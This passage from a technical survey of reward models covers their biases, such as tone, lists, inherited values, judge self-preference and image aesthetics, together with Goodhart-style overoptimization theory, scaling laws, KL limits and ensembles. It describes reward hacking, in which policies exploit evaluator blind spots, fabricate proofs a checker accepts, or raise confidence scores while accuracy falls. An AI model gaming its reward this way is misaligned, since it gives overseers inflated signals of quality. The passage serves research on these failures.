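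Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and kept the label. This lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a standard benchmark. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Because the added feature is always in the losing answer, the extra examples train the model to penalize lists, although people often like them.

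Behavioral data can mislead a reward model in a similar way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy a casual conversational reply, even one they enjoyed. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with each kind of reply, and satisfied users copy half of the factual answers but only 5% of the conversational ones. The copying rates are then 40% and 4%. A reward model that treats "not copied" as "disliked" would learn to strongly prefer factual answers, a preference no user holds. Wang and colleagues correct for this by estimating separately whether a user liked a reply and whether the user was likely to act on it. They report more accurate reward models but tested the method on simulated copying.

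### Measuring which features earn reward

Developers can't write a controlled test for every feature. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, instead measure many features at once with a regression. They studied a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, before and after training on 160,800 pairs of dialogues that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features, including those two, eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted

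$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,x_\tau(t)+\varepsilon$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for text $t$, $x_\tau(t)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two texts in pair $i$ have in common. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how much reward the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

Training mostly had the effect its designers wanted. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where rewards ran from about −8 to 6, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. But in 26% of pairs, the trained model still gave a higher score to the text people had rejected. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. (The paper's abstract links the 26% to pairs where a language-model labeler disagreed with people, but in the analysis it covers all pairs.) In 8% of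 pairs, the model had agreed with people before training and disagreed afterward.

GPT-4 Turbo rated the two texts as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. In the rest, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those that the reward model got wrong both times. Careless human labels would produce this pattern, and the 26% is close to the 28% disagreement between labelers in OpenAI's summary project. But the pattern could also appear if both models had learned the same idea of helpfulness from similar text. The researchers could not test this because they did not have the pretraining data.

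They did find that the reward model prefers a positive tone, which seems unrelated to the goals of training. They had another language model reword 1% of the dialogues and kept the cases where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the rewording made the preferred text less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%.

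### Values inherited from the base model

Preference data cover only a small part of what a reward model may have to score. Elsewhere, its scores depend heavily on how the underlying language model already represents text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer had been trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

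The new study compared ten leading reward models on 54 such questions, using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (achieving one's own goals) or communion (relationships with others). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing.

To isolate the base model's effect, the researchers built their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With about 100,000 comparisons, most of the gap disappeared, but that is more comparisons than OpenAI released from its summary project. Reward models built from a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.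 In another developer's pair of reward models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

The base models' own probabilities show the same difference. Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy can be turned around to find the reward that would turn one language model into another. Up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is

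$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y\mid x)}$$

Christian and colleagues weighted this quantity to keep words neither model would use from dominating it. "Freedom" then scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tried. These are mostly one-word answers, and a leaning toward freedom may hardly affect the score of a summary. It could matter more for advice on whether to emigrate, where raters have given few labels and the answers differ in these values.

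The way a reward is computed from the network can also add a preference. A standard reward model gets its score from an added final layer. Direct preference optimization implicitly uses a different reward, based on the probability that the language model gives to the text. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of model with the same data, loss and base models. The probability-based models were less accurate than the standard ones on paraphrased or translated answers, though they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. To raise a text's reward, a probability-based model must make that text's particular tokens more likely, which may not raise the reward of a paraphrase and can even lower it. The model can therefore learn to prefer certain wordings from raters who cared only about the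 meaning.

### Judges that favor their own family

Many LLM judges have had no training on labels for the task they grade, so their biases come largely from their general training. Researchers have often found that judges favor text written by themselves or by related models. But a judge may pick its own answers more often because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tests for bias by comparing the judge's scores with more trusted judgments of the same answers.

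In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practicing doctors, then had each model judge all eight unsigned answers by ranking them. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. Part of this gap arises because the other judges push an answer down when they move their own up. If every judge is equally biased, this effect accounts for one-eighth of the gap, leaving a bias of about 1.07 places. The bias persisted when the judges had no scoring rubric, and telling them who wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places.

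*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tests whether judges favor answers from their own model family, even when none of the answers are the judge's own. It compares how different judges treat the same family's answers, and finds an average bias of 6.7 percentage points across four families, with 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families gives a different result. Qwen seems to favor its own family by 16 points and Yi shows no favoritism, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest.

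Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own family. On average, they assigned about twice as much probability per token to such text, and accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. These judges were also sensitive to order. Reversing two answers changed the winner 55% of the time, more than the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

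Other studies find less consistent favoritism. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Gemma and Llama judges favored their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Ansari and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from different families, which could cancel some of the bias if no family dominates. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's makeup altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

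### Similar texts with different meanings

An embedding score measures closeness to a reference, so its biases depend on which differences the embedding records. The simplest way to embed a sentence is to average its word vectors, which discards word order. "The bride comforted the mother" and "the mother comforted the bride" then have a similarity of exactly 1.

Negation also has little effect. Suppose the reference is the nine-word sentence "You should take this medicine with your other tablets", and all word vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other. Inserting "not" before "take" reverses the advice, but the cosine similarity is still $9/\sqrt{9\times10}$, or 0.95. A correct paraphrase, "You should take this drug alongside your other pills", replaces three words and scores $6/9$, or 0.67. Real word vectors place synonyms closer together, which raises the paraphrase's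 score but doesn't lower the negated sentence's.

Modern embedding networks process whole sentences and can represent both word order and negation. How far apart they place a sentence and its negation depends on their training, because the cosine formula treats every direction alike. Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would not reveal an error in the reference, and it would lower the score for a true statement that the reference left out. Embeddings can also miss aspects of style, and Awuni and colleagues note that the embedding similarity they used to control for style does not separately measure lists or hedging.

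Embedding scores can also carry social biases from pretraining. CLIP scores an image by how similar its embedding is to the caption's. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on sets of images designed to differ only in attributes such as race and gender, and found that it generally ranked images of Black people last. CLIP wasn't trained on preferences, so raters' comparisons can't have caused this. Two reward models that were trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked images of White people highest. Optimizing images against these scores made many of the Black people in them look White.

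### One kind of beauty

Image reward models should follow the prompt even when a user wants something ugly, dim or sad. To test this, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model alter 300 ordinary image captions by adding requests for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colors. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each altered caption. Given the altered caption, a reward model should score the picture made from it higher whenever that picture fits the caption better. A large vision-language model judged the fit, and its ratings agreed closely with people's. In a separate test, reward models had to match a prompt describing a negative emotion to the right version of an edited picture. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

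| Model | Trained on human preferences | Unconventional look | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 97% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv2 | Yes | 57% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

CLIP and BLIP only match images with text, and CLIP correctly chose the unconventional picture 91% of the time. Several of the reward models are built from these two networks, so the failures probably come from preference training rather than an inability to understand the prompts. HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15.

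The way developers collected labels may explain some of this. For the HPSv2 dataset, raters were told to put image quality ahead of matching the prompt. For HPSv3, according to Guo and colleagues, annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers kept only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement. Discarding disputed pairs reduces noise, but it also removes many of the cases where someone preferred the unconventional image. Combining several reward models can offset some of their individual biases, but not a bias they all share. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that training against HPSv2 alone could make images too bright, detailed and vivid, while a combination of rewards gave more balanced results.

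### A reward for goblins

One such quirk appeared in ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI later traced this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favored these words, but a plausible cause is that mentions of whimsical creatures correlate with the playful style it was meant to encourage.

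The habit also spread to replies that didn't use the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks one reason is that it reused the model's own outputs as training examples. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In March 2026 the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it still had the habit. The company therefore added an instruction to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex, to suppress it.

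## What happens when a surrogate is optimized hard?

Optimization exaggerates a surrogate's errors because it favors high scores, and an output can score highly either because it is good or because the surrogate overrates it. For example, training turned a quirk of one reward into ChatGPT's goblin habit. How much harm this does depends on how the errors relate to quality.

### Selecting for noise

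Suppose a surrogate's score is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is an output's true value and $X$ is an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), the winner's score averages about 3.5. Its true value averages only about 1.8, because on average half of the winning score is error.

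Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both quantities are normal with mean 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u$$

This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. With 10,000 outputs instead of 100, the winner's score averages 5.4 and its true value 2.7, so both the shortfall and the true value have grown. Noise of this kind makes optimization help less than the scores suggest, but it never makes the outputs worse, so it can't explain why gold reward eventually falls.

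### Leaving out something that competes for resources

True value can fall when the surrogate omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system in which several valued attributes compete for limited resources. Its example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers value the sum of all four, but some are hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximize ad revenue plus engagement quality. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100.

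Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first because the feed starts with too little revenue and engagement. It then keeps taking resources from the attributes the proxy omits until the feed is worse than when it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true value ended below its starting level no matter which two attributes the proxy included.

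They also prove that if the process settles at some final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The proof assumes that every attribute uses up resources and that the proxy always increases with the attributes it includes. For the loss to have no limit, the omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough, and it must be impossible for any feasible gain in some attributes to make up for an ever larger loss in another. In the feed, the loss stays small because the omitted attribute can't fall below zero.

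A summary of fixed length also has limited resources, since a qualification takes up space that another fact could have used. If a surrogate rewards facts but not qualifications, the highest-scoring summaries will tend to leave qualifications out.

### Rare but enormous errors

Even errors unrelated to quality can make optimization useless if a few of them are very large. Suppose true values are normally distributed, as before, and scores are exact, except that one output in a million contains an odd string that adds between 100 and 1,000 points to its score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs is almost always a good one, with an average true value of 3.2. The highest-scoring of ten million almost always contains the odd string, and its average true value is close to 0.

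Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general results of this type in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is independent of true value, has a much heavier tail than true value, and meets a technical condition somewhat stronger than being heavy-tailed. As the developer accepts only higher and higher scores, the average true value of the accepted outputs then returns to that of unselected outputs, because an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme error. If the error is instead independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization first becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

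A KL penalty doesn't solve the heavy-tailed problem. Suppose that under the starting policy the probability of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, so a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such rewards once in a thousand outputs raises the average reward by more than 1, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.013. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires a KL divergence of only about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy is barely more useful than the starting one. This result doesn't require independence, but it shows only that these policies exist, and training may not find them.

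The two open reward models they tested seem safe in this respect. Across tens of thousands of texts, the rewards mostly looked normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but a policy that used the best one they found in 1% of its replies would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

This leaves a puzzle, because light-tailed, independent errors should not cause over-optimization, and over-optimization does happen. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors are related to quality. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause trouble. In one of their examples, the surrogate scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but its scores for outputs within one standard deviation of average have a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go mostly to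 mediocre outputs with lucky errors, and no amount of selection raises the average true value above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements in 2022. Tracking gold reward with human labels would have been very expensive, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the gold model's scores along the way.

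Gold reward rose and then fell. The researchers described its change from the starting policy as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d=5$, a KL divergence of 25, where its slope, $1-0.2d$, is zero. The gain is 2.5 at the peak and falls back to zero at $d=10$. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so reaching this peak would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. A developer using best-of-n would never see the decline with a proxy this good, but might with a worse one, whose $\beta$ is larger. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

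The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. They link $\alpha$ partly to noise and $\beta$ mostly to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within that data but stop being better beyond it. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

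Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence means different amounts of optimization under the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. Both methods use only the proxy's score, so this comparison doesn't show whether access to the proxy's gradient would change the outcome.

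*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. When win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced gold reward, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

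The OpenAI experiment shows how a surrogate departs from its labels under optimization. It doesn't show how labels depart from what people value, which is another way human judgment gets lost, because its gold model is correct by definition. The proxies and the gold model also had the same basic design, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

### How much optimization can the labels support?

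Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Developers have $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$. However they use the comparisons, the average gain over a starting policy that has no information about rewards is at most

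$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The term with $M$ comes from the limited number of suitable responses that were labeled. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the labels give no information about any others. The best of $N$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, so the labels can't support a gain larger than this value at $N = 2pM$.

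The bound grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, $M$. If $K$ is large and $p$ is 0.01, raising $M$ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 lifts the bound only from about $3.3\sigma$ to $4.5\sigma$, an increase of about 37%. The formula also suggests optimizing only until its two terms are equal, which happens at $K\approx5.3$ with 10,000 comparisons and $K\approx9.9$ with a million. Beyond that point, a larger KL limit can't raise the bound, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

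To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data, then measured the highest gold reward each proxy reached under best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

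Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. For the two larger proxies without noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The close fit is surprising because the model assumes that a label on one response carries no information about the value of any unlabeled one, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize. The team did not test human preferences or train a policy. Their second method, an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, only reweighted responses they had already sampled.

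### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor choice. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks outputs, while policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart it scores them. If all the outputs a policy is likely to produce have nearly the same reward, subtracting the average leaves values close to zero, so the updates are tiny.

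The researchers prove that training is slow when reward variance, the variance of the rewards given to the policy's own outputs, is low. The time needed to raise the average proxy or gold reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast, provided that it scores one good output much higher than everything else.

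They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the gold standard. Five proxies differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own outputs. The researchers made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between gold rewards without changing the ranking. They put every reward on a common scale because multiplying all rewards by a constant changes their variance. The table shows three of the five trained proxies, the sixth proxy and the gold reward.

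| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on an even mix | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy trained only on the existing dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking with small gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

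After one pass through the prompts, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The proxy that ranked outputs perfectly but with small gaps between their scores raised gold reward more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes, one proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself did. These correlations come from only seven rewards, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

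Accuracy matters more as training continues. With proxies, gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also found that one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy they tried and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for gold reward to rise as much. The best reward model differed from one policy to another, so a single leaderboard can't identify it. Best-of-n sampling avoids the variance problem because it uses only the ranking, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method.

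### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) proposes a single explanation for all these failures, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People judge outputs by many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and an evaluator compresses these into a simple score. Very different behaviors can then get the same score, as when a flawed checker accepts both a valid proof and a fabricated one. According to the hypothesis, reward hacking results from this compression combined with strong optimization and co-adaptation. Strong optimization pushes the policy into the evaluator's blind spots. In co-adaptation, the policy and the evaluator adjust to each other, which often stabilizes those blind spots instead of removing them.

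This account organizes known results well. The omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fall under compression, and the drop in gold reward in the OpenAI experiment falls under strong optimization. As a hypothesis, it has several weaknesses. In the survey's notation, the true objective is also a single number computed from many features, so it too gives the same score to very different outputs. Reducing many features to one number therefore can't be the problem in itself. The problem arises when the evaluator ranks outputs differently from the true objective.

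Giving a fabricated proof the same score as a valid one does not train a policy to favor fabrication. Wang and colleagues add that high scores are easier to reach in the evaluator's blind spots. This is plausible, since fabricating a proof is usually easier than finding a valid one. Researchers could test the claim by keeping the evaluator fixed and making the task harder, which should increase fabrication if the claim is right.

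Some of the evidence fits the hypothesis poorly. Compression doesn't explain why reward models also add preferences, such as the values that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining. Co-adaptation can't be necessary for gold reward to fall, because Gao and colleagues saw it fall even when they kept each proxy fixed. The survey offers the hypothesis to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, but Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Two small models are weak evidence about today's systems, though. The hypothesis also provides no way to measure compression, so it can't predict when a given surrogate will fail.

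Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure a proxy by the number of bits of information it carries about the true reward. A dataset of human choices can't supply more bits than it takes to store. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a fixed proxy for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information. They define a catastrophe as an outcome much worse than what a system acting at random would produce. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world to get it.

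This proof depends heavily on two conditions: optimizing an arbitrary reward almost always leads to outcomes far worse than random behavior, and the system finds the exact maximum of its proxy. Current language models are far from any such maximum because they are trained for a limited time and held close to a starting policy. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a system with the right limits on its capability produces valuable outcomes, so moderate optimization helps in their model too.

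### KL limits and early stopping

Most developers use a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows how the penalty's strength affects the harm that errors do. With penalty strength $\lambda$, the optimal policy weights each output by $e^{U/\lambda}$. Since $U=V+X$, the error $X$ contributes a factor of $e^{X/\lambda}$. If the surrogate overrates an output by 0.2, a penalty of 0.5 makes that output about 1.5 times too likely relative to one with no error. The penalty of 0.05 that OpenAI used for summaries would make it about 55 times too likely.

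A stronger KL penalty limits the gains from optimization along with the harm. Gao and colleagues found that adding the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Training settled at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as if it had been stopped early. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

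A KL limit that suits one training method may not suit another. Taking logarithms of the optimal policy shows that its gain in average reward is exactly

$$\lambda\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the optimal one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this to calculate the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n sampling came close to the maximum throughout, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it. The same KL divergence therefore allows best-of-n to exploit a surrogate much more than PPO can. This comparison used the reward that the methods were optimizing, so it doesn't show which method people would prefer.

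Early stopping is difficult in practice because the peak is hard to find. The OpenAI experiment used a gold score that was easy to compute at any point, but a developer who relies on human judges needs new comparisons at every checkpoint. Distinguishing a 61% win rate from a 59% one at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 4,600 comparisons per checkpoint. An average score can also keep rising while a rare, serious defect becomes more common. Stopping at the peak avoids the decline, but further improvement requires a better surrogate or new labels for the policy's new outputs.

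### Ensembles

Another common defense is to average the scores of several reward models, so that an output can't win by fooling just one of them. Suppose there are $J$ models, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$. The variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, four models reduce the variance to 62.5% of a single model's, the same as 1.6 independent models would. A hundred models reduce it to 50.5%, and no number of models can bring it below 50%.

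*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) connects this formula to optimization. If the averaged error is normally distributed with variance $v$, the score of the highest-scoring of $n$ answers exceeds its true value by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. With $\sigma=1$ and $n=100$, this limit is 3.0 for one model and 2.4 for the four correlated ones. The limit for the four models reaches 3.0 at about $n=1{,}600$, so a developer can search about 16 times as many answers with the ensemble for the same limit on overrating.

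Disagreement between reward models, which developers often treat as a warning sign, reveals only the errors that the models don't share. If every model overrates confident falsehoods by the same amount, that error causes no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal such an error, because the same scores would result if the confident falsehoods really were that much better. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a correct answer or a human fact-check.

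Theorems about ensembles can look more encouraging than this because of what they assume. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as developers average more reward models, the resulting policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the gold reward. The gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models. The proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero across training runs. A bias that all the raters share, or that comes from a common base model, breaks this assumption, and the researchers leave such biases to future work.

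*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimizing against one reward model often failed to improve the scores of another trained on the same data. Averaging several reward models' scores helped, and it helped more when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking remained because every model in the ensemble made similar errors.

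In a test by Afrin and Shihab, reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. A very weak model wrote the answers, and only about 37% of the problems had a correct one among the 32. An ensemble of five reward models picked a correct answer 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, and overrated its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average. In a separate test, four reward models shared so many errors that they were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes would look like errors shared by all four.

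*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on grade-school math problems. The reward was an ensemble's average confidence that the model's solutions were correct. The ensemble consisted of the model in training and three fixed models from different developers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average confidence kept rising.

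## Does following a surrogate's gradient do more harm than reading its score?

Best-of-n sampling and PPO use only a surrogate's score, and either can push a policy past the point where its outputs improve. The surrogate's gradient also shows which small change to an output would raise the score fastest. Following it might produce the same result sooner, or it might exploit flaws in the surrogate that sampling would almost never find. Image generation allows a good comparison because pixels are continuous and researchers have trained the same image model both ways.

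### Two ways to train an image model

An image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of, say, 50 steps until a picture emerges. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each step as a decision. The network predicts a mean, and the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution around it. The probability of each draw is easy to compute, although the probability of the finished picture is not. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), obtains one score for the finished picture $x_0$ and uses the score-function gradient

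$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $T$ the number of steps. All the steps behind a picture share its score, including steps that made it worse. The reward can be anything that returns a number, such as the size of the compressed image file.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, use the pathwise gradient instead. Their method, DRaFT, differentiates the reward with respect to the finished picture and carries the result backward through the denoising steps. If each step computes $x_{t-1}=f_\theta(x_t,c)$, the chain rule gives

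$$\nabla_\theta r=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t,c)}{\partial\theta}$$

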